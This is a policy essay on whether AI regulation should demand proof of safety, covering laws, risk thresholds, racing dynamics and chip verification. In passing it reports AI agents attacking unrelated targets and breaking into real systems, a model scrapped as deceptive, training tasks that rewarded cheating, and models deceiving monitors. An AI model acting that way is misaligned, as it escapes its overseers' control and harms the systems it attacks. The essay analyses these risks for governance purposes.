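An amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). One reason the European Commission gave for the delay was that the detailed technical standards for measuring compliance weren't ready.

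China came close to a technology-forcing rule in April 2023, when its internet regulator published a draft requiring AI-generated content to be true and accurate. No language model could guarantee that. Under the final rules, in force since August 2023, providers need only take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable.

China has since set pass marks in a technical standard issued in 2024. A provider must test its model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Much of the test is about politically forbidden content and discrimination, not loss of control. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered, which shows that trained networks can comply.

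| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Could a trained network comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Disclosure and outside audits | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Outside evaluation and approval before release | Yes, unless the regulator asked for proof |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing against safety standards | Depends on the standards |
| US executive order | In force | Voluntary access for government testing | Yes |
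| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Disclosure, plus testing of the largest models | Yes |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Documented evidence of accuracy, robustness and oversight | Yes |
| Chinese rules for generative AI | In force | Testing with pass marks | Yes |

The EU's high-risk rules come closest to requiring assurance, because developers must gather evidence for a particular use before sale. But for most uses outside regulated products, developers assess their own compliance. Only SAFE and MONITOR would give a regulator much discretion to demand assurance of frontier models, and the regulator would still have to decide what evidence to accept.

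### Political opposition

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. Since then, the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it worries that too much regulation will hold back development. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Congress had reached no consensus and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the same month that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

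Much of the argument has been about whether federal law should override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft that preceded FRONTIER. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The administration wanted to override state laws, but Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the idea a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that OpenAI proposed copying the main provisions of laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then overriding state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable shift.

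The politics may continue to change. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a poll by Transformer, the publication Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. But only SAFE has a Republican backer, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will also lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of this opposition has been to rules that trained networks could meet. Companies that can accept audits would also oppose a bill that required proof.

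## Is a demand for proof a halt under another name?

Supporters of a law requiring proof of safety have to decide what happens if no developer can supply the proof. Russell would keep any system without it off the market. His critics reply that no developer can give strong assurance for any frontier model today, so the law would stop frontier AI, and its supporters should admit that they want a halt.

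Developers provide some of the best evidence that no frontier model would pass. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI laboratories are unprepared for the consequences of rapidly rising machine intelligence. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Although Pachocki wasn't saying that current models are too dangerous to sell, a company that can't vouch for its next few models would struggle to prove them safe.

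How much the law would stop depends on which models it covered. If it covered models already on sale, developers would have to withdraw chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. If it covered only new models, it would freeze capabilities at today's level. A law that applied only above a higher level of capability would stop nothing until a developer reached that level, so it can hardly be called a disguised halt yet.

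### A safety car or an airworthiness certificate

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, after a week of warnings from inside the industry. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough to be made safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

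Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

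He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, calls this the first time a laboratory has promised to act alone, but considers the measures modest.

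Amodei stressed that companies would keep training models under his plan. He compared it to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows every driver when the track is dangerous but doesn't stop the race.

Russell replied in *The Guardian* within days. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), he thought the safety car was the wrong comparison, because safety shouldn't depend on how much time a slower pace leaves. A new aircraft can enter service only after it passes its tests and the government certifies it as airworthy. If that takes more than a year, people wait. Amodei's approach reminded Russell of Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping to have time to finish the tests.

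Pacing and Russell's rule give different results whenever safety work takes more or less time than expected. If pacing allows two years but the work needs five, a developer who only has to keep to the pace can release the system three years too early. If the work needs six months, Russell's rule allows its release a year and a half sooner than pacing would.

In practice, Russell and Amodei are closer than this suggests. Russell noticed that Amodei also wants models above a certain capability level to be certified as meeting safety criteria, which Russell regards as essentially his own proposal. Some advocates of pacing also define it in a way that resembles a temporary ban. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as moderating when companies develop AI above a specified capability level.

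Amodei and Russell still differ over what should happen while nobody knows whether a system is safe. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Until then it will continue, whereas Russell would have it wait until it has convinced a regulator that its system is safe. Amodei also wrote that the risks can never be zero but that the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies should police themselves, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei does, however, want legislation as well as promises from companies.

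The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell commented, "I think it's about time." OpenAI carried on developing other products, so a condition of release need not stop all development, although passing OpenAI's tests is a far lower standard than proof.

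### Testing the one-in-100-million figure

In the *Guardian* column, Russell put the tolerable risk of losing control of superintelligent systems at about one in 100 million a year. He contrasted this with the estimates of one in ten or one in five that he says some AI executives give. Whitworth gives the reasoning behind the figure: if one in ten million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

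Russell concluded that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This would be right if the risk were about 0.1% a year, or roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe spread over a century. But the executives' estimates are opinions rather than measurements, and most don't specify a period.

Russell's limit is very strict if judged only by expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, it allows an average of 80 deaths a year, while road accidents kill about 1.2 million. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and many people would want a lower limit for that reason.

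Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets looser limits for ordinary industrial hazards. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable, and one in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should face. A 0.1% annual risk of extinction would be ten times that maximum. Someone who finds Russell's number absurd could therefore choose a limit 10,000 times weaker and still conclude that the risk is too high, if the AI executives' estimates are anywhere near right.

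No developer could run a system long enough to show that it meets Russell's limit. The calculation that gave three billion failure-free hours for an aircraft component applies here. After *N* years without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident only that the annual risk is below about 3/*N*, because a system with that risk would have a 5% chance (about e⁻³) of getting through *N* years. A limit of one in 100 million therefore requires 300 million failure-free system-years, which a million copies of a model would take 300 years to accumulate.

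Running more copies doesn't solve the problem, because the formula assumes that each copy is an independent trial. Copies of one model can all fail together, like driverless cars that run the same software, and they can also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did. It also isn't enough for each copy to meet the limit. If a million copies each had an independent one-in-100-million chance a year of causing the catastrophe, the risk to the world would be about 1% a year. Russell's figure only makes sense as a limit for the whole world, so each year adds only one year of evidence, however many copies are running.

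Even a very long record would be of little use for estimating the risk of extinction. People can count car crashes and missed tumours, and correct their estimates as the failures mount. But anyone alive to look back will find a record with no extinctions in it, whether the annual risk was one in ten or one in a billion. Developers also keep replacing their models with more capable ones, which may fail in new ways. Reed, describing a planned research effort called Resolution, notes that experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence "from below".

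That leaves arguments about how the system works. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, some people worried that its collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists could reply that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, but nobody has a comparable natural record for superintelligent machines.

Nuclear engineers use another method. They calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and backup generators. If a reactor has four independent safeguards and each fails one time in 100, all four will fail together one time in 100 million.

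A developer could surround a neural network with four monitors and do the same calculation. But a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the others. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the model has found a trick that works on all four, the overall risk can't be lower than that. Nobody can rule out such a trick by reading the network's parameters. The developer would have to rely on something whose limits hold whatever the network does, such as a gatekeeper or a sandbox, and prove that those limits are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

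An analysable system powerful enough to be dangerous would also have trouble meeting Russell's figure. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculation of a tiny risk has to allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong:

*total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).*

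A proof might put the annual risk at one in a billion, assuming its world model is right. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the model is badly wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, the total is about one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times Russell's limit. Few engineers would claim more than 99.9% confidence in a model of how people and machines interact, so the limit, taken literally, would keep out almost any powerful general-purpose system, including one built by Russell's preferred methods. Systems that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as chess programs, would pass easily.

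### What could end the stop?

Defenders of a demand for proof usually reply that it is a condition rather than a ban, because the stop ends when somebody produces the evidence. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, but few people would call the FDA's rules a halt to medicine. Drug companies have to provide the evidence because they know most about their products and profit from selling them. If the FDA had to prove that a drug was harmful before removing it, the drug would in effect be tested on the patients who took it.

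The comparison with drugs works only because some drugs pass. A requirement that no product can meet is a ban in practice, and it may not last. From 1958 an American law called the Delaney Clause barred food additives that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists then learned to detect smaller and smaller traces, and the rule became harder to defend. When the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress stopped it. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and required only a "reasonable certainty" of no harm from them.

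The "red lines" that Russell proposed in 2023, which are bans on particular behaviours, would be an easier place to start. Developers would have to show before release that a system didn't, for example, break into other computers, instead of paying a fine afterwards. The permitted failure rate could depend on the harm. Russell has suggested that impersonating a human once a month might be tolerable.

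Counting failures works much better here, because people can usually observe a forbidden behaviour in a test and survive it. To show that a model tries to break into other computers in fewer than one in ten million tasks, a developer would need 30 million tasks without an attempt. If 10,000 copies each did 100 tasks a day, the test would take a month. The tasks would have to resemble real work, and a model that recognised the test might behave well only until its release. The tests would also miss any harm that nobody had thought to list. Even so, a developer would have to learn a lot about controlling its models to pass.

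Aircraft certification is a less helpful guide to dangers that arise before release. A certificate required only for sale would have come too late for the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. But if developers had to provide evidence before training a model, they couldn't get it by testing that model. Aviation regulators deal with this problem by allowing test flights under special permits that restrict who is aboard and where the aircraft may fly. A similar rule for AI could let a developer train and test a more capable model in isolation. Whether this amounted to a halt would depend largely on how secure the isolation had to be.

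Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that society can block one kind of AI and keep the rest. He would stop developers from building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and encourage them to build powerful tools that people can trust. He would still allow AlphaFold, which is extremely good at one task but takes no actions of its own, and driverless cars, which act on their own but only drive.

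This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the critics want to end AI altogether. It is much less reassuring for frontier companies, because their agents can already work alone for hours on a wide range of tasks and are moving towards the combination Aguirre wants to prohibit.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting also means more deaths from disease. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

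About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths, or about 0.075% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. For example, if a year of safety work cut the chance from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million lives on average. But if the chance were only one in 10,000, even removing it would save only 800,000.

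By this calculation, a delay is easy to justify if the risk is close to the executives' estimates and the extra time makes AI safer. Waiting until the risk fell to one in 100 million would cause far more deaths than it prevented. People who also count future generations could justify waiting much longer.

A halt to new models would not eliminate all the benefits either. Reed reports the view that there is a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if companies stopped training new ones.

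Some critics of a halt reject the estimates of risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as a potential superintelligence. If they are right, a halt would sacrifice a great deal to prevent something unlikely. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) accepts that AI could eventually be catastrophic but sees no realistic way for it to kill everyone within the next three years.

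Decker also argues that if the leading companies paused, less careful ones would catch up and take more risks. This is an objection to a pause by only some developers. It would apply to a rule binding all developers only if some of them could evade it.

### Safety cases as a graded alternative

Regulators could instead require a safety case, as the UN's draft rules for automated driving do, and demand a stronger one as models become more dangerous. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer might use:

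- The model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- It might be capable, but monitoring and other controls would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but there is good evidence that it won't try.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The argument from inability is the easiest to support, but it stops working as models improve. Developers can no longer claim that a frontier model couldn't break into a company's computers, so they have to rely on controls or on the model's good behaviour. Testers can measure the controls by having a model attempt sabotage 1,000 times. If the monitors catch 990 attempts, they miss about 1%. The overall risk also depends on how often the model would attempt sabotage in real use, which is much harder to measure.

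A miss rate of one in 100 is far from a risk of one in 100 million. Safety cases are more workable mainly because they let a regulator accept weaker evidence. This may be sensible, particularly for models that could cause serious but limited harm, as long as the regulator states how much risk remains. Theory might strengthen the evidence without providing a complete proof. Reed explains that Resolution could show, for instance, that one family of algorithms works where another fails, so companies would know which is worth developing.

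Graded rules can still force developers to wait. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety work has to progress enough at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe. If the work falls behind, the developer has to hold back, perhaps several times.

The five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November are also a graded approach: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. From the other side, Mowshowitz considers even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

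### Open calls for prohibition

Some campaigners openly ask for a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, were among the first to sign. Russell said the statement was only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense.

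That describes the condition about scientific consensus fairly well, and scientists could reach a consensus without proving that the risk was below one in 100 million. The condition about public support is different from an airworthiness certificate, which doesn't depend on whether the public likes the aircraft. A developer could prove its system perfectly safe and still not be allowed to build it, because people didn't want to live with machines more capable than themselves.

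ControlAI, a London campaign group, goes further. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, to give countries time to set up institutions that could manage it. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the stop |
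|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months passing |
| Amodei's pacing, 2026 | Rapid gains in capability, but not training | Enough time for safety work, confirmed by outside evaluators |
| Russell's certification | Release of powerful systems that lack evidence of safety | Evidence that meets the criteria |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
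| ControlAI's plan, 2024 | Development of superintelligence | 20 years passing, with institutions in place to manage it |

A prohibition on superintelligence would restrict weaker systems too, though it looks narrower than a demand for assurance from every frontier model because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Developers can't reliably predict what a training run will produce, so a regulator would have to draw the line somewhere below superintelligence. ControlAI's plan does this partly by prohibiting AI systems that improve other AI systems. That rule would have affected few products in 2024, but the leading companies now use their models this way, so it would immediately disrupt how they build new ones.

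## What if one country or company goes first, or others cheat?

A law that kept unproven AI off the market would bind only developers within its reach. Even if it applied to imports, as the American limits on car emissions did, a foreign rival could still get ahead in other markets and in military and scientific systems that are never sold.

Suppose two developers, A and B, are in different countries and each decides whether to assure its systems. The table shows their scores for each outcome, with A's first. Higher scores are better.

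| | B assures | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A assures | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A doesn't | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B assures, A scores 3 by assuring and 4 by not assuring. If B doesn't, A scores 1 by assuring and 2 by not assuring. A does better without assurance in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is why neither moves first.

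An agreement with penalties can change the result. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* and impose a fine *F*, cheating on a rival who assures scores 4 − *pF* on average. Assuring scores 3, so it is the better choice when

*pF > 1.*

If inspectors catch one cheat in five, the fine must exceed 5 to deter cheating, which is more than a developer can gain by winning. If they catch four in five, a fine above 1.25 is enough. Repeated inspections catch more cheats, and ten independent ones, each with a one-in-five chance of success, would catch 89%.

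No court can fine China or the United States, so the most likely penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. A country that cheated would then gain 1 point at first and lose 1 in every later round. It would end up worse off if the competition went on for years, but cheating would still benefit it if the first round decided the competition.

### When the winner can lose too

The scores above assume that an unassured system does what its developer wants. Suppose instead that racing by either developer brings a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The average scores become:

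| | B assures | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A assures | 3, 3 | 0.7, 2.8 |
| A doesn't | 2.8, 0.7 | 1.4, 1.4 |

A no longer gains by cheating if B assures its system, because cheating scores 2.8 and assuring scores 3. With these scores, this holds whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 25%. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, since B's system may cause the catastrophe whatever A does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each developer would assure its system if it were confident that the other would, but the danger gives neither a reason to go first.

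*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of precaution, so a winner that takes half the possible precautions has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

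A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, each will choose

*precautions = μ / (e × n),*

up to the maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the difference between the highest and lowest capability a team could have. With *μ* = 1:

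- Two teams with an enmity of 1 take half the possible precautions, so the chance of disaster is 50%.
- Five such teams take a fifth, which raises it to 80%.
- Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take full precautions, and the model predicts no disaster.

A larger *μ* means that precautions set a team back less relative to differences in capability. Reducing the alignment tax therefore makes the race safer even if the teams remain enemies.

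More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that giving teams more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For the two hostile teams in the first example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it stays at 67% if they also know each other's. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes precautions equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If full precautions would take a year and the leader is three months ahead of a completely hostile rival, the leader will take only a quarter of the precautions.

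This complicates inspection, because checking that everyone is obeying the rules may also reveal how close the race is. But the model contains no agreements or penalties, so it doesn't show that inspection would do more harm than good. In the model, one team also wins everything, which makes racing more attractive than it would be if several companies could share the market.

### Would executives stop if everyone else did?

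In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports Russell's account that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did. Russell thinks an executive who refused to release anything until the control problem was solved would put the company out of business and be fired by the investors.

In a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Russell calls this, a developer keeps going even when its rivals stop. Executives who would really stop if everyone else did are instead in a stag hunt, which is more hopeful because they need confidence in one another more than the threat of a large fine. Still, an executive who offers to stop gives up nothing until the others accept, and Amodei's essays ask for slower progress, not a stop.

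Companies may also need legal help to cooperate, because rivals that agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult without government support. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed joining rival laboratories in a voluntary pause. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

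Russell interprets such statements as a signal to governments to step in. One chief executive told him that governments wouldn't do so until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered this the best case. In the worse case, governments would do nothing and a larger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe would follow.

### The training pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety work fell behind, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports. Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work anyway.

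| Company | When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month |
| OpenAI | Summer, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Summer, announced 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September, reported 26 September | Training of its latest models | Over by 23 October, when OpenAI announced that it had resumed |

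Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the April freeze happened because the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded cheating. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put each one back only after fixing it. The summer pause followed incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Nolan describes it as a pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic says it paused only the riskier tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

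OpenAI first paused after the Hugging Face break-in. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. The company barred internet access before it resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

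Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security rules, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. It won't charge customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

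METR's figures give a rough estimate of the capability lost. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, delaying all of a company's research by two weeks would make the tasks its models can do about 9% shorter than they would otherwise be. The actual loss was probably smaller, because much of the research continued.

Nobody has published data on whether rivals gained. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers after its first pause. Siddiqui reports that in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much computing power. Both companies also kept releasing models. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before it went on sale, so the effects of a pause might not appear until later models.

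This was an easy test of the competitiveness objection, because the two leading companies paused parts of their work in the same summer, after incidents of their own, and neither stopped for long. It suggests that a company can survive a few weeks of partial delay, but tells us little about what would happen if one company spent five years trying to assure a model.

Outsiders also had trouble telling who had paused. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return could not have relied on public statements.

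### What could inspectors check?

Russell's suggestion of controlling chips instead of software is plausible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments could license the sale of these chips and record who owns each one and where it is.

A chip's owner might lie about its location, but physics limits the lie. An inspector's server can send the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

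*distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.*

If a chip replies to a signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to check its chips' locations, so the location checks for a chip register could start soon.

Large data centres are hard to hide. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a network at intervals during training. Inspectors would rerun a randomly chosen interval, and if the declared program and data didn't produce the next saved copy, they would know the records were false.

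Tegmark and Omohundro would build the rules into the hardware. Their chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met certain requirements, such as stopping on a set date or working only in a set place. Russell has also proposed hardware that checks proofs, so that a computer would not run software unless it had been shown to be safe. But such hardware would need a criterion for what makes a general-purpose model safe, and nobody has written one yet. For now, a chip could more usefully check that a large training run had a licence.

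Two studies from 2025 assess which methods could support a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers locating chips, confirming that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and checking that the results of safety tests are genuine. It concludes that many of the best technical methods weren't yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. It also considers how to verify a rule that allows frontier development only after a safety case, which is close to what Russell wants.

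In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were optimistic that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each independently had a one-in-five chance of detecting a violation, the six together would have a 74% chance. But many of the devices had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

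Inspectors could therefore start well before chips designed to enforce an agreement are ready. A new chip takes two to three years to develop, so one begun in 2027 would probably not arrive until 2029 or 2030. Older chips would still be in use then. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would be only an eighth of the total after three years, but they were enough to train the frontier models of 2026.

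### Smuggling, better algorithms and open-weight models

American export controls have shown how hard it is to keep track of chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, December 2026) reports that Huang now believes smugglers are moving computers that contain Nvidia's chips.

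The middle estimate is more chips than the 140-megawatt data centre would hold. But smuggled chips spread among many buyers are much less useful for training one large model, and gathering them in one place would make them easier to detect. The controls also began without a reliable way to locate chips after sale, so an agreement that included one should do better, at least for new chips.

Better algorithms are a slower but more certain problem. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow more and more capable models, and a regulator that kept lowering the limit to prevent this would have to inspect ever smaller sites. AI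 that helps with research could shorten the halving time. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so limits on computing should also slow this progress somewhat.

Open-weight models are the most immediate difficulty. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

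If only the companies with closed models had to spend a year on assurance, anyone could download a more capable open-weight model before they finished. Open-weight developers might slow down, though, because some of them train their models on the outputs of closed models and would have less to copy if those stopped improving.

Once a developer has released a model's parameters, no government can recall them. A trillion parameters stored at half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight large AI chips. Inspectors who look for huge data centres would never find that server. An agreement would therefore have to cover training or release, and it would do little without China because the leading open-weight model is Chinese.

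### How Washington and Beijing reacted

Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump refused to slow American development because China might catch up. China's foreign ministry took offence at Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition".

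Some Chinese observers had already questioned the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A leading company has an interest in keeping everyone where they are, so its rivals may distrust even a sincere proposal.

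The tone improved when Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said AI should always remain under human control and told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

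These agreements don't limit what either country may build. After the meeting, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). China responded more warmly, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

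In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that their dialogue was to include sharing AI testing methods. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither side had explained publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

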